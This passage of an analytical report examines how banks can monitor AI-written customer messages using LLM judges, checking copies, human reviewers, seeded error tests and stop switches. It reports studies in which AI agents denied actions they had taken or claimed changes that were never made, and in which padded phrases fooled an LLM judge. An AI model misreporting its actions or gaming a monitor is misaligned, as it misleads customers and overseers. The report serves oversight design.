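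Vendors' descriptions give little information about accuracy. *Banking Done Right* (2025), a paper by the makers of the retail banking assistant Ryt AI, claims that hallucinations were observed in fewer than 1.5% of production cases. The figure covers only detected hallucinations, so the true rate could be higher. Oracle's *Automatic Compliance Check using GenAI* describes a feature that checks transcripts of collections calls against the main US debt-collection law. Oracle gives no accuracy figure and recommends verifying the output independently.

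Even a published score may not apply to a bank's messages. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of four freely available guardrails, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Most of the researchers worked at Bloomberg, the financial data company. In four exercises, participants tried to provoke unsafe answers from AI systems that answered financial questions. Trained annotators labelled 772 of the 7,340 answers unsafe.

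The researchers first ran each guardrail with its standard instructions, then added descriptions of financial risks such as investment advice and market abuse. They measured false alarms on 649 ordinary business questions.

| Guardrail | Unsafe answers caught, standard | False alarms, standard | Unsafe answers caught, expanded | False alarms, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
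| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 0.2% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 11% | 0.5% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 2% | 0.0% | 25% | 32.8% |

The best detection rate was only 25%, and the guardrail that achieved it also flagged almost a third of ordinary questions. Most of the guardrails failed to flag "Should I buy SPY today?", a request for advice about a well-known investment fund.

The guardrails were designed mainly for violence, hate and similar dangers, so their poor results on financial rules are not surprising. They also did worse than advertised on the dangers they were meant to cover. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score reflects fewer missed faults and false alarms, Llama Guard 3's developers reported 0.94 on their own test. Gehrmann and colleagues measured 0.34 in the closest category of their data.

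These results come from models that are now old, and they cover investment and capital markets, not consumer lending. They show why a bank should test a guardrail on its own messages, but they are poor evidence of what the best current models can do.

### Newer tests of LLM judges

Newer language models catch far more violations when they have the policy to check against. For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) created 318 customer-service conversations for insurance, healthcare and airlines. They planted violations by secretly giving the simulated agent some wrong instructions, and kept only those that another language model had missed. The models being tested then had to find the violations using the correct policy.

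GPT-4o caught 51–57% of the violations, depending on the industry, GPT-5 caught 78–84%, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91–95%. But even Gemini 3 Pro assessed every turn correctly in at most 57% of conversations, a demanding standard because it also had to name the applicable rule each time.

A small model that the researchers trained on 1,400 airline examples caught 87–89% of the violations, more than GPT-5, including in industries that were not in its training data. A bank with good examples of breaches may therefore not need the largest model. Two of the researchers worked at Cresta, which sells contact-centre software, and another did the work while there.

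Yang, Yao and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's errors and found it too strict with sound replies and too lenient with faulty ones. It sometimes rejected paraphrases that the policy allowed. In other cases it passed replies in which the agent kept talking to a customer when the policy required a transfer to a person. In debt collection, a similar judge might reject a harmless rewording of a disclosure and pass a reply that offers sympathy but not the required help.

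Broad principles are harder to apply than specific instructions. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested language models as judges of invented UK cryptoasset promotions. One large open model was right 96% of the time about whether promotions were fair, clear and not misleading, and 74% of the time about the Consumer Duty. Keyword rules scored 52–54%, about the same as guessing.

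Sarkar then added compliant-sounding phrases, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", to promotions that still broke the Duty. The model's accuracy on these fell to 27% because it counted the phrases as evidence of compliance, although the offer itself had not changed. A bank that repeatedly rewrites drafts until an LLM judge passes them could produce this kind of text without anyone intending to deceive the judge.

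Sarkar also tried a cheaper arrangement in which keyword rules decided the clear cases and the language model saw only the uncertain ones. This arrangement got every padded promotion wrong on the fair-and-clear principle, because the keyword rules misjudged them as clear cases and the model never saw them. A bank can use a cheap filter to stop messages, but shouldn't let it exempt messages from other checks.

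These results need caution. A single author wrote the rubric and labels, a language model generated the promotions, and only 28 had the padding.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules and an LLM judge to check seven language models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in banking and five other sectors, for a total of 840 runs. In 466 runs, the model achieved the right result but broke a required procedure. The LLM judge alone flagged 329 of these failures, the fixed rules alone flagged 38, and both flagged the other 99. Some of the 466 may be false alarms, because the same two checks defined what counted as a failure.

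An expert reviewed 120 other conversations to help refine the judge. The judge caught 83 of the 93 failures the expert identified (89%) and wrongly failed 4 of the 27 sound conversations (15%). It may be less accurate on new conversations because the researchers used these 120 to improve it. The expert was a software engineer, not a compliance lawyer. Genesys, a contact-centre software company, partly funded the study.

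### Huyut's simulated bank

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested whether a second copy of a language model could prevent violations by the first. Four open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, acted as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. They had tools for actions such as refunding a fee or cancelling a loan, and a manual based on EU rules. Huyut ran 156 cases with each model under five arrangements, 3,120 episodes in total, and scored what each agent did and wrote.

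In one arrangement, the agent worked alone. In another, a second copy of the same model, with access to the manual and the conversation, checked each action and message before it took effect.

| | Agent alone | With the checking copy |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| Episodes with a wrongful refusal | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Correct on loan withdrawals | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Correct on unauthorised transactions | 68.8% | 87.5% |
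| Input tokens, relative to the agent alone | 1 | About 1.8 |

The checking copy reduced violations by a third, from 60 to 40 in 624 episodes. Wrongful refusals did not increase, although Huyut had expected them to. This may not hold for other tasks. In a mathematics test that Huyut cites, a checker of this kind rejected 35% of correct answers.

The checking copy did not help with loan withdrawals. Customers had 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement and gave calendar dates, so the models had to count the days. Huyut suggests that the checking copy makes the same counting errors as the copy it checks. That is plausible but probably incomplete, because the rule for unauthorised transactions also involved dates and the checking copy helped there. Going over that rule's 13-month limit may be easier to notice than going one day over a 14-day limit. A few lines of ordinary code can count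 the days correctly, and Huyut recommends using code for rules that depend on arithmetic.

In another arrangement, the agents had to search the manual instead of having all of it in the prompt. They broke rules in 17.1% of episodes where the search missed the relevant section, compared with 10.3% where it found one. An LLM judge that has to search a long policy could fail in the same way.

Huyut, the study's only author, works for a bank, and an AI assistant drafted much of the design, code and text under his direction. The simulation had only two synthetic customers, with scripted messages. The models were of moderate size and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger models might count dates correctly. Some rules were stricter than the law, so a violation in the simulation would not always be illegal. Huyut did register the hypotheses and tests in advance, which makes the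 result for the checking copy more credible.

### When the message and the action disagree

Huyut also compared what the agents told customers with what they had done. In 26.1% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent denied the action it had taken. In the typical case, a customer asked to withdraw from a loan after the deadline. The agent processed the withdrawal, then answered her next message by saying it could not do so because the deadline had passed. A reviewer who read only the chat would record a correct refusal, and the customer would believe she still had a loan that the bank had cancelled.

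One cause was that the models listed their actions before writing the message. The denials were most common when a model produced both in a single reply. In several episodes, the model corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal.

This part of the analysis was exploratory. Two language models labelled the denials, and Huyut counted only those both models agreed on, then checked a sample of 100 episodes by hand. The scripted customers also pushed back as if the agent had refused them, which may have encouraged the agent to say it had. The 26% is therefore a rough estimate, but the episodes still show that a bank can't rely on conversations alone to check conduct.

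An agent can also claim to have made a change that was never made. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), false claims were the largest class of violation, with 290 runs. Typically, the system refused a change and the language model then told the customer or a colleague that it had been made. Huyut found almost no such claims, perhaps because tools in the simulated bank always worked unless the checking copy stopped them. A real monitoring layer that blocks actions creates more opportunities for false claims, so it also needs to check what the agent tells the customer after a block.

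An LLM judge needs both the conversation and the action log to find either mismatch. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) gives the judge the agent's instructions, the conversation and the record of its tool use, and asks, among other questions, whether the agent claimed an action it did not perform. A bank should also ask the judge whether the agent denied an action it did perform, since the first question would not reveal the problem Huyut found.

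Checking the action log can't replace checking the conversation either. In the banking tasks that Yu and colleagues created, the models achieved the right result in 132 of 140 runs, but they also followed the required process in only eight of those. For example, a model could file a payment dispute correctly without telling the customer that the bank also needed written confirmation. The log would show a valid dispute, and only the conversation would show that the notice was missing. Some of the required steps came from institutional procedures, so not every failure would break the law.

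### Why a checker can repeat the writer's errors

If the model that checks messages is a copy of the one that writes them, both have had the same training and will often misinterpret the same rules. The checker's average detection rate can then be misleading, because the checker may catch many errors in general but few of the kind the writing model tends to make.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten LLM judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated, and 1 that the judges always erred together. If *n* judges all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

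*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the researchers' figure. A hundred such judges would still be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, so a bank that paid for more than a few judges would learn little from the extra checks.

Choosing a different supplier only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more when models share a developer or underlying design, and also when the models are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues likewise found stronger overlap among highly accurate judges, including those from different companies. Using a different type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

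But different models don't always make the same mistakes. On the padded Consumer Duty promotions, Sarkar's two judges from different model families agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* recommends sending cases where models strongly disagree to experts instead of averaging the scores. This doesn't catch cases where the models make the same mistake.

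The writer and checker can also share a faulty source. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues used one specification to instruct their voice agent, generate its training examples and define its tests. They audited the specification and found 11 defects, three of which the tests could not detect. Similarly, if a bank gives the writer and the LLM judge the same outdated price list with a £21 late fee, both will accept £21 in Priya's email. The bank could find the error only by checking the ledger or another independent source.

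### What false alarms cost

Like human reviewers, automated monitors can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when most messages are sound. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a system in which 1 query in 10,000 is malicious and the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Even if the guardrail catches every malicious query, it blocks about 100 safe queries for each malicious one.

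The same arithmetic applies to the invented bank that sends a million messages a month, 2,000 of them faulty. Suppose its monitoring layer has a detection rate of 89%, like the judge in *CXBench*, and a person spends one minute on each alarm:

| False-alarm rate | Faulty messages flagged | Sound messages flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Full-time staff to check the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
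| 15% | 1,780 | 149,700 | 1.2% | 18 |
| 5% | 1,780 | 49,900 | 3.4% | 6 |
| 1% | 1,780 | 9,980 | 15% | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 1,780 | 998 | 64% | 0.3 |

The first row uses roughly the false-alarm rate that Yu and colleagues measured. In their test, 83 of the judge's 87 alarms were correct, because most of the conversations had failures. With the same rates, only about 1 alarm in 85 would be correct at the invented bank. Real rates could be quite different, since the test's 27 sound conversations are too few for a precise estimate and a short email has fewer places to go wrong than a long conversation. When a vendor says that 95% of its alarms are correct, a bank needs to ask how many faulty messages the test contained.

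If the bank blocks flagged messages automatically, it saves staff time, but at a false-alarm rate of 15% it would withhold 149,700 acceptable messages a month from customers. Some of these would be offers of help to people in arrears, or notices that the law requires the bank to send.

A bank can reduce false alarms by making a check less sensitive, but the check will then usually miss more faults. The right balance depends on the rule and the message. If the fee stated in an email doesn't match the ledger, that is strong evidence of an error, so the bank can block the email at once. A tone problem flagged by an LLM judge is weaker evidence, and may justify delaying a collections email but not a routine service message.

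## Combining automated checks with human review

A bank can use software to flag suspicious messages and have people decide what to do with them. The software checks every message, which people can't do, and people deal with its many false alarms. Regulators, banks and their suppliers disagree about how much checking people still need to do themselves.

### Can another AI system replace the reviewer?

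Morgan (2025) argues in *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI slop*, an ABA Banking Journal article, that AI output needs expert review, and "not from another AI agent". Morgan works for Pega, which sells workflow software. His best reason is that a bank's data leaves out much of what its staff know. When he ran lending operations, people who wanted service-level details for every area had to ask him or his team. This reason applies to a loan adviser who knows about a customer's severance payment, but less to someone who approves hundreds of reminders a day and knows only what the screen shows about each customer.

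Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA) also want people to stay involved. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said people should check AI results at numerous points in a long process, such as credit assessment, as well as at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui set a lower bar for tasks such as identity checks, where he said banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Moody's *Human in the loop* describes a survey of 600 risk and compliance professionals, in which 42% called human oversight mandatory and about 5% were comfortable with AI that works without it.

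*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process instead. The consultancy BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that asking employees to review AI output can create a false sense of security.

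The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published in June, gives the example of a chatbot that handles routine enquiries alone and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated or demand exceeds its capacity. The draft accepts that AI may sometimes have to do the monitoring, although the firm and its staff remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that this may be needed because people can't approve each of the hundreds of steps an agent can take towards a goal, and the agent can make a mistake at any of them.

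In its final guidance, published in October 2026, the FSB describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear triggers for when an AI agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

Cost is part of the dispute. In a letter to The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable costs of running a bank's customer-service agent. That cost explains why banks want less oversight, but it doesn't show whether the oversight works.

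The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Morgan accepts that software can process routine cases if people step in above certain thresholds or check samples, and the FSB wants people to approve the riskiest actions. They still disagree about whether a person needs to read an ordinary message that no automated check has flagged. Making an executive responsible for a chatbot won't by itself stop a faulty message, because it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the transcripts.

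### A million messages with both checks

The invented bank sends 1,000,000 messages a month, 2,000 of them faulty. Suppose its software catches 80% of the faulty messages and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It would flag 1,600 faulty messages and 19,960 sound ones, or 21,560 in total.

If reviewers catch 60% of the faulty messages in this queue, they stop 960. The other 1,040 still reach customers, 400 because the software missed them and 640 because the reviewers did. At a minute per message, reading the queue takes fewer than three full-time reviewers. They spend about 22 minutes for each faulty message they stop, compared with 14 hours when they read a random sample.

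The table compares this with other arrangements. It assumes that reviewers wrongly stop 1% of the sound messages they read.

| Arrangement | Messages people read | Faulty messages stopped | Faulty messages sent | Sound messages stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2% sample, no software | 20,000 | 24 | 1,976 | 200 |
| Reviewers check all alarms and catch 60% | 21,560 | 960 | 1,040 | 200 |
| Reviewers check all alarms and catch 35% | 21,560 | 560 | 1,440 | 200 |
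| Software blocks every flagged message | 0 | 1,600 | 400 | 19,960 |
| Software blocks wrong figures, reviewers check other alarms | 19,762 | 1,280 | 720 | 1,188 |

Automatic blocking stops the most faults, but it also withholds more than 12 sound messages for each faulty one. The option in the last row withholds far fewer sound messages because it blocks only when the evidence is strong and sends the remaining alarms to reviewers. It assumes that half of the 1,600 detected faults are figures that don't match the ledger, and that checking figures against the ledger wrongly flags only 0.1% of sound messages. This combination stops more faults than the 1,200 that 119 people would catch by reading every message.

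Reviewers may also miss fewer faults in the queue of flagged messages, where about 7.4% of messages are faulty, compared with 0.2% of all messages. People searching pictures missed fewer targets when targets were more common, but it is uncertain whether this also holds for emails.

### If reviewers trust the software too much

A reviewer who upholds every alarm produces the same result as automatic blocking, at the added cost of her salary. But she may instead get used to releasing flagged messages after a glance, because about 93% of the alarms are false. If her detection rate falls to 35%, she stops 560 faults instead of 960.

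Trusting the software too much can also make it harmful when employees send each AI draft themselves. Employees who catch 60% of faults would stop 1,200 faulty messages without the software. If they assume that unflagged drafts are fine and carefully read only the flagged ones, they stop 960. Another 240 faulty messages then get through, although the employees save a great deal of time. A warning about tone can have a similar effect within a single message, because the reviewer may check the tone and overlook the balance.

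### If both miss the same faults

Suppose 500 of the 2,000 faults come from an outdated account record that both the software and the reviewers rely on. Neither can detect these faults, because the messages match the record. If the software flags 80% of the other 1,500 faulty messages (1,200) and reviewers stop 60% of those (720), then 1,280 of the original 2,000 reach customers.

Reading the messages that the software passed is also less useful if reviewers share the software's weaknesses. Of these 978,440 messages, 400 are faulty. Reviewers whose errors were unrelated to the software's would catch 240 of the faulty messages, but the work would take about 116 full-time reviewers. If they tended to miss the same faults as the software, they might catch hardly any. For ordinary messages, this supports the regulators who doubt the value of checking every output. It doesn't justify skipping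 review when a single missed fault could do serious harm.

### Routing by consequence

Banks can decide in advance which messages a person must approve. The simulated bank in Huyut's study had similar rules for its assistant's actions. The assistant could refund up to €50 in fees per conversation, or €200 for a business customer, and had to escalate larger refunds.

The amount of money involved is a sensible basis for deciding which refunds need human approval, but it works less well for messages. A message that wrongly gives the minimum payment as £25 involves little money, yet it could lead to a late fee and a mark on the customer's credit file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring approval above a set value or for vulnerable people. Pan's letter adds reversibility and uncertainty as factors. A bank could therefore require approval for any message that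 mentions legal action, refuses a payment plan or goes to a customer in a breathing space, whether or not the software flags it.

An alert for frustrated customers, which is the FSB's example, would miss someone who politely accepts a wrong balance. Triggers for human review can also go out of date. Steptoe notes that an agent's risk can change when a bank gives it more authority or access, even if the model stays the same. A chatbot that explains payment plans needs different triggers once it can also set up those plans.

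Some of the best evidence for routing comes from medicine. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI risk score decided whether one radiologist or two read each image, and the programme found more cancers with less reading. But a radiologist still read every image, so the trial doesn't support leaving low-risk messages unread.

One large international bank has published results for a related design in fraud detection, described by The Asian Banker. An AI agent proposes rules, and the bank's analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The system helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. The results don't separate the effect of human approval from that of the new rules, or include the number of bad rules the analysts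 rejected. The design would suit cross-selling, where analysts could approve a rule that excludes anyone who has recently paid late.

Morgan describes another bank, Santander in Brazil, whose legal experts helped train and refine AI for its legal operations over three months. Accuracy rose from about 66% to over 99%. This supports using experts to improve a system before launch, but legal documents differ from customer messages, and the figures don't measure what reviewers caught after launch.

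### Facts and authority for the reviewer

Reviewers need to see the up-to-date account record beside the draft, taken from a source other than the prompt. The evidence for this is fairly good, since untrained consumers in the FCA's experiment caught most errors that conflicted with the data on their screens. The lawyer at Pressler & Pressler had no such independent source.

The Financial Stability Board suggests that systems could counter overreliance by giving confidence scores for their outputs. A bank should test this before adopting it, because fuller explanations in the FCA's experiment made people more confident and less accurate. Showing the reviewer the account facts before the software's verdict may be safer.

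A reviewer who finds a fault in one message also needs the authority to pause the campaign. If the invented bank sends its 33,000 daily messages over ten hours, and a tenth of them are missing a required sentence, about 330 more customers receive a faulty message every hour she waits for permission.

The evidence on reviewers' authority comes mainly from failures such as Wells Fargo's, where managers gave overloaded signers even less time. That case doesn't show how many faults a reviewer with more authority would have prevented, but a bank could measure its own delays by planting a fault in a test campaign and timing how long staff take to stop it.

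### Seeded error tests

A seeded error test directly measures the reviewers' detection rate. The bank copies real drafts, puts an error in each copy, such as a wrong balance, a missing disclosure or an invented threat, and mixes the copies into the reviewers' normal work. Reviewers know that tests take place but not which messages are tests. The delivery system must block the planted messages even if a reviewer approves them.

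The more faults a bank plants, the more precisely it can estimate the share its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 50% to 69%. If they catch 12 of 20, it is about 39% to 78%. A bank that wants a separate rate for each of five kinds of fault would have to plant about 100 of each kind, or 500 in total. Reviewers would need a little over eight hours to read those messages at a minute each.

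Faults must also remain about as rare as in ordinary work, or the test will be too easy. Keeping them rare is simpler in a queue of flagged messages. Planting 100 faults among the invented bank's 21,560 alarms raises the share of faulty messages from 7.4% to 7.8%. Planting 100 in a random sample of 20,000 messages, which contains about 40 real faults, more than triples the share.

The bank can use the same planted faults to find out whether reviewers and software tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the software misses 40 of 200. The bank then mixes those 40 into the ordinary unflagged messages it gives reviewers. If reviewers usually catch 60% of faults and they catch about 24 of these, the overlap is probably small. If they catch four, they are a poor backup for the software.

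The simulation in which most doctors missed planted errors worked in much the same way. Airport security uses the method routinely. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and shows the screener whether she found them. These examples show that the method is practical, although emails may need more varied faults than X-rays do, and a test covers only the faults somebody thought to plant.

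### Rejection rates and reading times

The FSB recommends looking for reviewers who always approve what an agent proposes, and for patterns of rejection that suggest the agent has a wider problem. Rejection rates are easier to interpret in a queue of flagged messages, once the bank has carefully reread a sample to learn how much of the queue is faulty. With the rates in the main example, reviewers should reject about 5.4% of what they read. A reviewer who rejects 0.5% of a similar mix of messages is probably approving them without checking.

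Reading times can also reveal hasty reviews, as they did with the four-second review at Pressler & Pressler. But a long reading time doesn't prove that a review was careful, because an employee can leave a draft open while doing something else. Tests that plant errors in drafts to see whether reviewers catch them are harder to game, so banks should give those results more weight than reading times.

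Reviewers' incentives also matter. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. If a bank pays reviewers for speed and checks only once a year how many test faults they missed, they will probably hurry.

The Business Times letter proposes judging each checkpoint by whether it catches serious problems, changes an action or only causes delay. Pan accepts that some checkpoints may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers seldom intervene. A low rejection rate alone is therefore not a reason to remove a checkpoint. Testing whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors would be a better guide.

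### A random sample of unflagged messages

Seeded error tests can't reveal faults that nobody has thought of, and reviewers who read only flagged messages never see the ones the software passed. The FSB recommends that people periodically spot-check generative AI output. To find faults that the tests and the software miss, these spot-checks must include randomly chosen unflagged messages.

At the invented bank, a monthly sample of 5,000 unflagged messages contains about two faulty ones, and reviewers catch one of them on average. Checking the sample takes about 83 hours, which is a lot of time to stop one faulty message. The sample is more useful for detecting when the software starts missing more faults. If a supplier's update made the software miss 1,600 faults instead of 400, the sample would contain about eight faulty messages. Reviewers would catch about five of them instead of one,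 and the bank would have reason to investigate.

The bank should draw the sample from the delivery system's list of sent messages, because the monitoring software's list could have gaps like those in the review queue at TD Private Client Wealth.

### Stop switches

A stop switch lets a person halt or limit an AI system. The FSB describes options ranging from a complete shutdown to a gradual transfer of work from the system to people. A gradual transfer is often better for customer messages, because a bank that stops everything may also fail to send notices that the law requires. The bank could use approved templates for those notices and pause all other messages.

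*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that the OCC and two other US regulators were asking banks how they can shut down autonomous systems.

A switch that stops an automated system only helps if someone uses it in time. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because faulty software kept sending orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and that nobody had acted on them. A bank therefore needs a named person on duty who receives the alarms and can use the switch. An automatic pause after repeated failures is a useful backup at night.

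Employees should also practise for AI failures. National Law Review recommends including them in incident exercises and checking that the bank can suspend AI agents, withdraw their access and continue critical work by other means. A live chat service needs enough staff to take over the conversations when its AI is suspended, or customers will be left without an answer.

### Finding and compensating everyone affected

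The FSB lists the customer's right to contest an AI output as a form of human oversight, but this right only helps customers who know that something is wrong. Priya, whose email gave a late fee of £21 instead of £12, may pay without noticing the error. Once the bank discovers such an error, it has to look for other customers who received the same wrong information.

Steptoe advises banks to consider whether they can identify affected customers and reconstruct what the system did. To do both, a bank has to keep each message it sent, the prompt version and the account data at the time. With these records, software can compare every late fee quoted in past messages with the ledger and list the mismatches.

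Unfair wording is harder to trace. If the bank reruns an LLM judge with a 2% false-alarm rate on one day's 33,000 messages, the judge will wrongly flag about 660, which would take 11 hours to read at one minute each. Searching only the messages from the faulty prompt would reduce the work.

Customers' losses may also differ. One customer who overpaid by £9 needs the money back, but another may have gone overdrawn or borrowed elsewhere to pay. Software can calculate the overpayment from the ledger, but an employee may have to ask about the other losses, so the letter of correction should invite customers to report them. The case for this work rests more on the bank's duties to its customers than on trials of how well it succeeds, but the bank can at least check the action log to confirm that it paid every promised refund.
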